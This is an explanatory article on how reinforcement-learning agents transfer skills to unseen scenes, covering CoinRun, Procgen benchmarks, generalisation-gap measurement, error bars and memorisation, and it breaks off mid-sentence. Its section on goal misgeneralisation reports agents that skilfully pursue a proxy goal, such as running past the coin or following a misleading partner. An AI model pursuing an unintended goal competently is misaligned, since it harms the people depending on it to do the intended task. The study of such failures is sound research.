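# Transfer of Learned Abilities to New Environments: Varied Training Scenes and Shortcut Learning

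## What it means for a learned ability to transfer

In machine learning, an agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. Examples include a program that plays a video game, the controller of a robot arm and a language model that shops on a website. Each acts in an environment, a setting with its own rules, observations, actions and rewards. Developers can train an agent in only some of the situations it will later meet. A learned ability transfers if the agent still has it in situations it wasn't trained in.

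A learned ability often does not transfer to a new environment. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) noted that agents that have mastered ten levels of a video game often fail badly on the eleventh. To study the problem, they built CoinRun, a small game simple enough to explain most of the ideas needed to understand the subject.

### Learning to play CoinRun

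In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for taking the coin. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The agent sees only a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character.

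In reinforcement learning, the agent learns which buttons to press by trial and error. It starts by pressing them more or less at random and occasionally reaches the coin. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable. After many millions of steps, the result is a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s.

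The algorithm tries to make the policy's return as large as possible. Return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, and the discount factor γ is a number at or just below 1. If a coin is worth 10 and γ is 0.999, an agent that reaches the coin in 50 steps has a return of about 9.5, and one that needs 500 steps has a return of about 6.1. An agent that dies before reaching the coin has a return of 0, regardless of how far it ran.

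An agent can also learn from demonstrations. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, developers record an expert's play and train a network to predict, for each recorded screen, the button that the expert pressed. This needs no reward, so Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe imitation as an alternative for tasks where the environment gives no feedback. However, the recordings cover only the places where the expert went. One mistimed jump can land the agent on a ledge where the expert never stood, and from then on it has no examples to follow. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that a policy can have a low error on the states an expert visits and a large error on the states the policy itself visits.

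A policy cloned from demonstrations can reach situations they did not cover, even in a familiar level, whereas an agent that learns from reward has at least practised dealing with the consequences of its own mistakes. Still, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points to tasks that agents learned from human demonstrations and that competing reinforcement-learning methods could not solve. It advises developers to look first at what the demonstrations cover. In a level new to both kinds of agent, it is uncertain for either whether what it learned will transfer.

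### A family of scenes

CoinRun's levels are procedurally generated, which means a program builds each one from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same level. The program first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then chooses how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2³² possible seeds, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. A scene is one concrete instance of an environment, such as a single CoinRun level, maze or kitchen.

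To reason about training on some scenes and testing on others, researchers need a description of the whole family. The usual one is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The contextual version adds a context c, which identifies the scene. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a full definition, and an episode under it runs as follows:

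1. Chance picks a context c from a distribution p(c).
2. The episode starts in a state s₀ drawn from p(s₀|c).
3. At each step the agent receives an observation φ(s, c) and chooses an action a.
4. The environment moves to a new state with probability T(s′|s, a, c) and pays a reward R(s, a, s′, c).
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the episode ends, and c stays the same throughout.

In CoinRun the context is the seed, but in other families it may be a list of meaningful quantities. The context can change only the appearance of a scene, as in a benchmark where it sets the colours of objects and the camera angle. It can also change the dynamics. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), contexts differ in physical properties such as gravity and friction, while the reward function stays fixed. In other cases the context changes the reward,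 as when a self-driving car gets a new destination. Only the set of available actions is the same in every scene. Some agents can observe the context, such as a self-driving car that is given its destination, but a CoinRun agent never receives the seed.

Developers then choose a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. Write J(π, C) for the average return of policy π over scenes with contexts from C. The generalisation gap is

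Gap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test).

Held-out scenes are test scenes that the developers kept out of training. The same formula works with success rates in place of returns. In experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, one CoinRun agent solved about 99% of its 100 training levels and 67% of new ones, a gap of about 32 percentage points.

An agent can have a small gap between its training and test performance and still be bad at the task. A policy that presses buttons at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is close to zero. If the test scenes are easier than the training scenes, the gap can close even though the agent has not improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging an agent first by its performance in the test scenes. They keep the gap as a secondary measure for breaking ties, or for users who care more about avoiding an unexpected drop in performance than about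 getting the highest average score.

### How different is the test?

The formula leaves open how C_test relates to C_train, and a great deal hangs on that.

The mildest test of transfer gives an agent new scenes made by the same process as its training scenes. This test is standard in the Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games, starting with CoinRun, that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In the easy version, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays levels from the full range of seeds.

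A harder test uses scenes that are out of distribution, meaning that a different process produced them than produced the training scenes. A robot trained in simulation faces such a test when it works in a real room. The change can look trivial to a person. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained agents on the default version of the Atari game Space Invaders, then tested them on a variant where the player's protective shields slide from side to side. These agents averaged 259 points on the variant, while agents trained on it from the start for the same number of frames averaged 754. The agents used DQN, an early and widely used deep reinforcement learning method, and their networks were trained from scratch, so the result may not hold for large pretrained models.

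Transfer to a different environment, with other tools or rules, is harder still. Most work on this kind of transfer concerns agents built on language models, because text can serve as the interface to a shop, a search engine and a simulated kitchen, whereas a network that turns game screens into button presses cannot fill in a search box. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat going from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as staying within one domain, and going from shopping to solving mathematical problems as crossing into another. The gain from training can be much smaller in a new environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with seven billion parameters on household tasks in a text simulator. Its score on such tasks rose by 65 points, but its scores in four other environments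 rose by an average of only 3 points.

The borders between these tests are partly a matter of judgement, since a shop with a redesigned checkout could count as a new scene or a new environment. But the claim that an agent "generalises" means little unless the reader knows which test the agent passed. Liu and colleagues observe that much of the published evidence for generalisation from reinforcement learning comes from within-domain tests, and such results are not evidence about new environments.

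### With or without further training

Two results are comparable only if both tests also used the same rule about whether the agent may keep learning in the test scenes. In zero-shot transfer, developers freeze the network after training so that it learns nothing more, then measure what it does. In few-shot transfer, the agent first gets a small amount of practice in the new setting.

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games that lets agents practise on the test levels. It sets aside 11 of 58 levels for testing and gives the agent a million time steps of further training on each. A standard algorithm scored 1,489 on average when it started from nothing on each test level, and 3,128 when it had first trained on the other levels. People who had practised for two hours on the training levels scored 7,438. The algorithm's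 zero-shot score, measured before any practice on the test levels, hardly rose after the first few million steps of the earlier training, but its score after practice kept improving until about 50 million. Earlier training can evidently help an agent learn a new level faster without making it much better at that level from the start, and a zero-shot test alone would miss this benefit.

Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, a zero-shot policy can depend on everything the agent has observed so far in the episode. An agent that tries a door, finds it locked and goes to another is still performing zero-shot, because its network has not changed. Kirk and colleagues also argue that zero-shot performance matters even for systems that will keep learning, because an agent would not be safe to deploy unless it performed reasonably well from the start.

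### Success, and two ways to fail

Put a trained CoinRun agent in a new scene and there are three possible outcomes.

- **Success:** the agent gets past the obstacles and takes the coin.
- **Capability failure:** the agent runs into a saw, or gets stuck against a wall.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** the agent gets past every obstacle, skips the coin and runs on to the end of the level.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the last of these in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* simply by moving the coin in CoinRun. In the ordinary game the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "take the coin" and "run to the right" require the same behaviour and earn the same reward. Running to the right is a proxy goal, one that matches the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere.

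Return cannot separate the two failures, because an agent that dies at the first saw and one that runs past the coin both get 0. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's recorded path, τ. The first is that the path comes from a policy that pursues some reward function, not necessarily the intended one. The second is that it comes from a "device", a policy picked without regard to any goal. A case counts as goal misgeneralisation if return is low and the goal-directed explanation fits better on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). They computed these quantities in a small grid world. For their video-game agents, they instead proposed a plausible proxy goal and checked that the behaviour fitted it.

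Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new scene, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task. Suppose the coin sits on a ledge too high for any jump the agent has learned, and the agent runs to the right-hand end instead. This could count as goal misgeneralisation under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, but under the stricter definition it is a capability failure. Both definitions concern behaviour, and neither requires the agent to want anything or to hold a representation of a goal inside its network.

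The distinction matters because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed skilfully and accumulated negative reward, whereas acting at random would usually have earned it a reward of 0 or 1.

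### Why the question stayed hidden

For years the main benchmark in deep reinforcement learning was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games designed to test whether one learning algorithm could master many different games. Each agent was scored on the same game it had trained on, so the benchmark did not test whether the learned policies generalized. Nichol and colleagues called this training on the test set. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reported the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games, but this result does not show how well any of the policies would perform in a changed game.

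The games were also fully deterministic. Each began in the same state, and the same sequence of button presses always produced the same result. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that an agent could therefore score highly by memorising one good sequence. They recommended adding randomness to the effect of the agent's actions. Cobbe and colleagues (2020) thought this a superficial remedy, because the agent still meets nearly identical states repeatedly.

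They tested the worry by imitating the Atari arrangement in their own games. Agents played a fixed sequence of levels, always starting from the first and moving on only after completing the current one. In most of the games they became competent at the first several levels, and their training curves looked like steady progress. The experimenters then put the levels in random order and found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

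## Measuring transfer on held-out scenes

A full measurement of transfer on held-out scenes has five steps:

1. State which ability must transfer, and to which scenes. These could be new levels from the same generator, or kitchens with different furniture.
2. Divide the scenes into a training set and a test set before any training starts.
3. Train separate agents on training sets of increasing size, with the same amount of practice for each agent.
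4. Freeze each agent's network and run it on the test scenes.
5. Plot the average score on training scenes and on test scenes against the number of training scenes.

One agent and one training set are enough to measure a generalisation gap. The curve also shows whether more scenes would close it.

### The CoinRun curve

In the standard example, the CoinRun experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents. Eight had fixed training sets, ranging from 100 to 16,000 levels. The ninth got a new random seed in every episode and so trained on about two million different levels. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, so an agent with 100 levels replayed each one thousands of times. They ran the whole experiment five times with newly generated training sets, and computed each score from 10,000 episodes,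 each on a level drawn at random from the relevant set.

The table gives the percentage of levels solved, for a small network with three convolutional layers and for a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network: training | Held-out | Gap | Deeper network: training | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
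| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 2.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The small network overfit substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and some overfitting was still visible at 16,000. The deeper network had almost no gap between its training and held-out scores at 4,000. Between 100 and 4,000 levels, the small network's gap shrank by about 21 points, but its held-out score rose by only about 12. The other 9 points came from a fall in its training score. A plot of the gap alone would have made the improvement on new levels look almost twice as large as it was.

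In CoinRun, the small network did worse on its training levels when it had more of them to learn. In a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, the training score fell at first but then rose as the number of levels increased. This variant scatters several coins over a larger level, so the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns 9 more. After two billion time steps, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. The average training score was 10.4 with 1,600 levels and 16.0 with an unbounded supply.

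Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training score to an implicit curriculum. Some generated levels are much easier than others, and an agent can learn a skill in an easy level that helps it in a hard one. As the number of levels grows, the agent is more likely to learn skills that work across the training set instead of relying on routines that work only in particular levels, so its score on the training set rises too. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for example by removing the easy levels.

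Another test used RandomMazes, in which an agent searches for a goal while seeing only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around it. The gap between performance on training mazes and new ones was harder to close than in CoinRun. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, they solved 99% and 87%, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. CoinRun's figure of 4,000 levels therefore doesn't show how many another task needs.

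### What later benchmarks changed

Cobbe and colleagues extended the experiment to the 16 games of the Procgen Benchmark, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of the games, the training score again rose with the number of levels once the training set was large enough.

Measuring such curves takes a lot of compute. One training run in Procgen takes about 24 GPU-hours, so nine training sets with five repetitions would need more than 1,000 GPU-hours for a single game. For routine use, Cobbe and colleagues recommend measuring a single point on the curve. At the hard setting, this means training an agent on 500 levels, which is near where generalisation begins to take effect. A competition at NeurIPS 2020, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning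 Benchmarks* (2021), used the suite to compare entries on generalisation across many games. The shorter protocol makes methods easier to compare, but it cannot show whether a method that helps with 500 levels would still help with 50 or 50,000.

In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues advise against using how fast agents improve on unlimited levels as an easier measure of generalisation, even though every level is then new. Well-chosen settings can speed up learning without making an agent any better at generalising from a limited set of levels. The paper uses a fixed set of 500 levels to compare regularisation methods, which are meant to reduce overfitting.

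Researchers still plot the full curve when training takes little enough compute. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (2026), for instance, plots the fraction of unseen tasks solved against the number of training tasks in four simulated control problems, including ones with a drone and a robot arm.

### Choosing what to hold out

In a game like CoinRun, experimenters can control little besides the number of seeds used for training. Kirk and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of benchmarks that build every scene from a seed. An agent might fail in new levels because of unfamiliar backgrounds, wider gaps or a new arrangement of saws, and experimenters could not tell which from its score.

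They prefer environments in which researchers can set such factors directly, and illustrate this with friction and gravity. Suppose that some training scenes have friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the others have gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. Three test sets then ask for different things:

- **Interpolation:** friction is 0.7 and gravity is 1, which is within the range the agent practised.
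- **Combinatorial interpolation:** both are 0.5. The agent has met each value, but never the two together.
- **Extrapolation:** friction is 0.2 or gravity is 1.5, outside anything it has met.

Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a policy trained from scratch by standard methods to extrapolate correctly. They think it would also need something like prior knowledge from related environments. A single score averaged over all three test sets would hide how performance differs between them, which a developer needs to know. They therefore recommend reporting a separate score for each kind of test and building environments that combine procedural generation with controllable factors. Procedural generation provides variety, and controllable factors let an experimenter look for shortcuts by changing one cue at a time.

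Many environments come with no split between training and test tasks. *Vintix II* (2026), which trained one model on many control problems, had to create its own split for the driving simulator MetaDrive, with 16 training tasks and 5 test tasks. It also held out 3 of the 12 environments it used from the ControlGym collection. The team preferred to hold out environments whose observations and actions had the same format as those of some training environment. This is sensible, since the model might otherwise have no way to apply what it had learned. But another team could reasonably hold out a different three and get a different result, so reports of such results should list the held-out tasks.

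### How precise is the measurement?

In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 95% of episodes on its training levels and 70% on held-out levels, a gap of 25 percentage points. Each figure comes from 10,000 episodes, and every held-out episode uses a different level.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. For a success rate p measured in n independent trials, it is

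SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

This gives a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30/10,000), or 0.46 points, for the held-out score and 0.22 points for the training score. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.46² + 0.22²), or about 0.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, from about 24 to 26 points.

Suppose that the 10,000 held-out episodes use only 100 levels, with 100 attempts at each. In the extreme case, the agent either always solves or always fails each level. Then 99 of the 100 attempts at each level add no information, and the test contains only 100 independent observations. The standard error of the held-out score becomes √(0.70 × 0.30/100), or 4.6 points, and the interval for the gap runs from about 16 to 34 points. An experimenter who used n = 10,000 in the formula would report a standard error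 ten times too small.

Most agents fall between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the general case for questions put to language models, and the same algebra applies to game levels. With n levels and K attempts at each,

SE² = (V + W/K)/n.

V is the variance of the agent's true success rate from level to level, and W is the average variance due to chance within a level. More attempts per level reduce only W's contribution to the standard error. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. One attempt at each of 100 levels then gives a standard error of 5.0 points, and 100 attempts per level reduce it only to 2.9. To go much lower, the experimenter needs more levels. On a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that treating the questions as independent made the standard error a third of its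 correct size.

With very few scenes, even the corrected formulas fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that they rest on the central limit theorem, an approximation for large samples, and are unreliable below a few hundred data points. The adjustment for shared passages has the same problem when there are few passages. In a procedurally generated game, the experimenter can easily add scenes by using a new level for every test episode. Adding scenes is much harder with real kitchens or a set of five driving tasks.

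The error discussed so far applies to a single trained agent. Showing that a training method produces better transfer also requires accounting for luck in training. In CoinRun, the deeper network's held-out score with 100 training levels had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across the five repetitions, far more than sampling error over 10,000 test episodes could explain. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games. They found that reliable comparisons of median scores would take roughly 50 to 100 runs, whereas most published results came from three or five.

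They also reanalysed published Procgen results. For pairs of methods where one had supposedly improved on the other, they estimated the probability that the supposedly better method would do better on a randomly chosen game. Several of these probabilities were only 50–70%, and one was 40–50%, no better than chance. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) likewise warn in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that common practice in the field produces weak statistical evidence.

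Miller recommends testing both agents on the same levels and averaging the level-by-level differences in their scores. This makes the comparison more precise without more test runs, because some levels are hard for every agent and that shared difficulty cancels out. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the measured difference is half what it would be if each agent were tested on independently sampled levels.

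### How a precise measurement can still mislead

Developers can overfit to the test set without training on it. Every reinforcement-learning method has hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses. A developer who tries 50 combinations and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test scenes to build the agent, and some of the winning score is luck. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best settings can depend strongly on the random seed used for tuning. Papers seldom report which seeds were used for tuning, so readers cannot tell whether the same seeds were also used for the final test. Eimer and colleagues recommend using one set of seeds for tuning and another for the final test. For transfer, the equivalent is to tune on a third set of scenes, separate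 from the training and test scenes, and leave it out of the final test.

If hundreds of teams try ideas on the same games and publish the ones that work, the field will gradually select methods partly for how well they suit those games. *Building2Building* (2026) raises this concern about existing generalisation benchmarks, which are mostly video games or robotics tasks, and proposes building control as a new domain.

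Test scenes can also resemble the training scenes too closely. ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (science experiments) are text environments with official held-out tasks, but each of these tasks belongs to a group that also appears in training. ALFWorld has 6 such groups and ScienceWorld has 10. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of a language model beat ALFWorld's rule-based expert and came close to the maximum score. The experimenters therefore made a stricter split, training on groups of easy tasks and testing on groups of hard ones. This removes the near-duplicates, but a low score could now come from either the difficulty of the tasks or their unfamiliarity. Training another agent directly on the hard groups would help separate the two by showing what score is achievable there.

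Generated training and held-out scenes can overlap even when the two sets share no seeds. RandomMazes includes mazes only three cells wide, and there are so few of these that two seeds can produce the same maze. Comparing the scenes themselves is safer than comparing their seeds.

A trained agent can have a small gap between its scores on training and held-out levels because it does badly on both, as an agent that presses buttons at random would. Cobbe and colleagues found this in some Procgen games, where agents trained on 500 levels did badly even on those levels.

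An average can hide scenes in which the agent always fails. A held-out score of 70% might mean that the agent has a 70% chance of solving each level, or that it always solves 70% of levels and never solves the rest. The difference matters to someone deploying a robot in one particular house. To tell these cases apart, the protocol in *No Regrets* (2024) samples 10,000 levels known to be solvable, runs the agent ten times on each, and selects the levels where it did worst. It then runs the agent again on those levels and reports the new average.

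The second run is essential because some levels score poorly in the first run only by chance. Suppose an agent has exactly a 50% chance of success in every level and makes four attempts at each. It will fail all four attempts in about 6% of levels and succeed only once in another 25%. The worst quarter of levels will come from these two groups, with an average success rate of about 19%. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026), a benchmark for simulated four-legged robots, reports this figure from a simulation with 2,000 levels. When the simulation used one set of episodes to choose the levels and another to score them, the estimate was 49%, close to the true 50%.

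Averages over whole games have a similar flaw. Agarwal and colleagues note that an agent can score zero on nearly half the games in a suite without changing its median. One or two games with very high scores can also dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a performance profile, a curve showing the fraction of runs that exceed each possible score. Total failures show up as a drop at the left-hand end of the curve.

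### What a benchmark result promises

Suppose a new training method does better on held-out levels in all 16 Procgen games, and the experimenters have avoided every error above. A developer of warehouse robots still has to decide whether to use it. Eugene Vinitsky, in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (2026), argues that every paper on a reinforcement-learning algorithm is really about this question. Nobody needs a better Atari player, so results on such benchmarks matter only because of an "unspoken promise" that they will carry over to some other, unnamed problem, which Vinitsky calls the hidden challenge problem.

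The transfer promised here is that a method's advantage over its rivals will hold in new environments, where developers will train new policies. CoinRun instead uses held-out levels to measure whether a policy works in new scenes. However many test levels Procgen has, they are not evidence that a method's advantage will hold in new environments.

Vinitsky uses this to explain why PPO is still so common about ten years after its introduction. He thinks better algorithms probably exist, but readers can't tell from a paper's benchmark results which ones would help them, so they take the core idea and ignore the numbers. PPO is the safe choice because it has worked in games, robotics and language models. Newer techniques tend to become common only after they have been part of a prominent success. Computer vision had less of this problem because its main benchmark, the ImageNet image collection,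 was interesting in itself and resembled many other problems people wanted to solve.

The essay contains no original measurements, and PPO may instead have survived because its rivals are only slightly better. But the Procgen reanalysis supports part of the argument. If a reported improvement is little more reliable than chance on the benchmark's own games, readers are right not to expect much from it elsewhere.

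Vinitsky doubts that the field will agree on a set of problems worth solving for their own sake. He instead proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of benchmarks and keeping the changes that improve on the previous best under an agreed ranking rule. This would take a lot of compute, since even 50 training runs can be too few for a statistically significant result. Fast simulators such as PufferLib make the plan more practical, but they favour algorithms that need many environment steps over those that spend their time computing updates. He also concedes that these benchmarks would still be stand-ins for a problem the field has not specified.

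The error formula for repeated levels shows why the number of environments matters. For a claim about new environments, all the levels of one game are repeated attempts at a single environment, so a suite of 16 games gives a sample of 16. The formula also assumes a random sample of the cases of interest. The Procgen games are not a random sample of the problems developers will face, so the true uncertainty is larger than any standard error computed from them.

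## Why agents memorise their scenes, and training methods that reduce it

An agent that solves almost all of its 100 CoinRun training levels but only two-thirds of new ones has learned solutions specific to particular levels. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) compare such an agent to a speed-runner, a player who has memorised a level and races through it. Someone playing the level for the first time has to be more careful.

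### How memorisation happens

Suppose that level 37 is the only one of 100 training levels with two enemies before the first platform. Memorisation could go like this:

1. The two enemies distinguish level 37 from the other 99. An unusual background would do just as well.
2. The level never changes, so the same button presses always have the same result there.
3. In one attempt, the agent happens to take a running jump before the landing place is in view. There is no saw there, and the agent reaches the coin sooner than usual.
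4. The training algorithm makes that jump more probable whenever the network receives a similar picture.
5. After thousands of replays, the network has in effect stored a separate solution for level 37. In a new level that also starts with two enemies, the agent makes the same jump and may land on a saw.

Memorising scenes can raise an agent's training score, which is what the training algorithm maximises. Bertran and colleagues prove that, on a finite set of levels, the best policy that uses the level's identity scores at least as well as the best policy that ignores it, and sometimes better. Consistent with this, their CoinRun agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 out of 10 on those levels, while an agent trained on an unlimited supply averaged 9.14 on the same 500. On the levels it solved, the agent with unlimited training levels also took about 5 frames longer on average, in episodes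 that typically lasted 45 to 50 frames. On new levels, however, it averaged 9.05, compared with 7.47 for the agent trained on 500 levels.

In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained networks contain the information needed to tell levels apart. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then fitted a linear classifier to predict the level from the network's internal activity on a single screen. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. This shows that the information is available to the policy, but not that the policy uses it. Better evidence that it does is that, across games and training variants, networks that contained more information about the level tended to have larger generalisation gaps, with a correlation of 0.6.

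### A bound on the generalisation gap

Bertran and colleagues turn this connection into an inequality, by adapting a result from the theory of supervised learning:

E |J(π, L) − J(π)| ≤ √( 2D² · I(L; π) / |L| )

- L is the set of training levels, drawn independently from the whole family, and |L| is their number.
- π is the policy that the agent learns from L.
- J(π, L) is its average return on the training levels, and J(π) is its average return over the whole family.
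- E is an average over all the training sets that chance might have produced.
- D is a constant large enough that the expected return always lies between −D/2 and D/2.
- I(L; π) is the mutual information between the training set and the policy. It measures how much someone who inspected the policy would learn about which levels it came from. It is zero if training would have produced the same policy whatever the levels.

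The bound gives two ways to shrink the gap: use more levels, or make the policy depend less on the ones it has.

With realistic numbers, the inequality gives a very weak guarantee. If returns lie between 0 and 10, D is 20. For 500 levels, the right-hand side is then √(1.6 × I), with I in natural units of information. To guarantee an average gap of at most 1 point, I must be below 0.63, which is less than one bit. Above about 90 bits, the guaranteed limit exceeds 10 points, the largest possible gap, so it is uninformative. A network with millions of weights can easily store more than 90 bits about its training levels. The inequality is therefore more useful for explaining what drives the gap than for predicting its size.

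The bound also covers only the gap between training and test scores, which can be small because an agent does badly everywhere. Garcin and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. They measured how accurately a classifier could identify the current level from the network's internal activity, which is easier to estimate than the mutual information in the theorem but not quite the same thing. When they made agents train mostly on the levels that were hardest to identify, the classifier's accuracy fell from 49% to 19%. These agents had the smallest gap of any variant but also the worst test score, because they had learned less. The bound also assumes that training and test levels come from the same family, so it doesn't apply to levels outside that family.

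### How limited training hides part of the task

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that memorisation comes partly from the training objective, so a network that recognises the right features may not be enough to prevent it. Even a good learner can pick the wrong strategy if it is optimised only for performance in training.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otter enclosure. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which finds the otters 95% of the time in every zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows where they are. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so an algorithm that maximises training return will choose map reading. In new zoos, where the handwriting is unfamiliar, the robot might read only 80% of maps correctly. Peeking would then succeed 15 percentage points more often,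 although it was the worse strategy in every training zoo. Following the map would become the better strategy in new zoos only if the robot trained in enough zoos to read more than 95% of new maps correctly.

The map contains everything the robot needs, so the task is fully observed in the usual sense. But a robot that has seen few maps can't be sure how to read a new one, so the location of the otters is partly hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability. It comes from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to a lack of knowledge rather than to chance in the world.

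The effect appears in an image-guessing game that is almost ordinary image classification. In each episode, the agent gets a picture of a piece of clothing from the FashionMNIST collection and has to name its category. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong guess loses the agent 1 point and it must guess again for the same picture. An agent trained with DQN learned to give one fixed answer to each picture, which is ideal for training pictures, whose labels it has learned. On a new picture, if its first guess was wrong, the agent repeated that guess until the episode ended. Two simple variants performed equally well in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely.

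In an invented example, the agent gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and these probabilities are accurate. If it tries the labels from most to least likely, it makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 wrong guesses on average. If it always gives the top label, it never finds the right one in 40% of cases. An agent without memory can't tell which labels it has already tried, so its best option is to guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here those probabilities are about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the agent makes 1.7 wrong guesses on average.

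Game-playing agents can show the same weakness. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) ran identical trained networks either by sampling each action from the policy's probabilities or by always taking the most probable action. On new levels of the game Miner, sampling scored 5.9, always taking the top action scored 0.6, and a policy that ignored the screen and acted at random scored 1.2. In Fruitbot, always taking the top action did better than sampling, scoring 25.8 against 22.9. Keshari suggests that the deterministic Miner agent may repeat a failing route that sampling would eventually leave, but did not isolate the cause. The agents had only 8 million steps of training, so many of their preferences were still weak.

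### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues describe the problem that an agent with limited training faces at test time as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state.

Let M stand for a possible environment, including how all its unseen scenes behave, and let D stand for everything the agent experienced in its training scenes. (This D has nothing to do with the constant in the bound.) A prior P(M) says how plausible each environment was before training, and the posterior P(M|D) says how plausible it is afterwards. An episode of the epistemic POMDP then goes as follows:

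1. Chance draws an environment M from P(M|D).
2. The agent starts in M and observes its ordinary state s, but not which M it is in.
3. The agent acts under the rules and rewards of M until the episode ends, and M stays fixed throughout.

The full state is the pair (M, s). In the guessing game, each M is a different rule for labelling pictures, and all of these rules agree with the training labels. The return of a policy in this process is its average over the possible environments:

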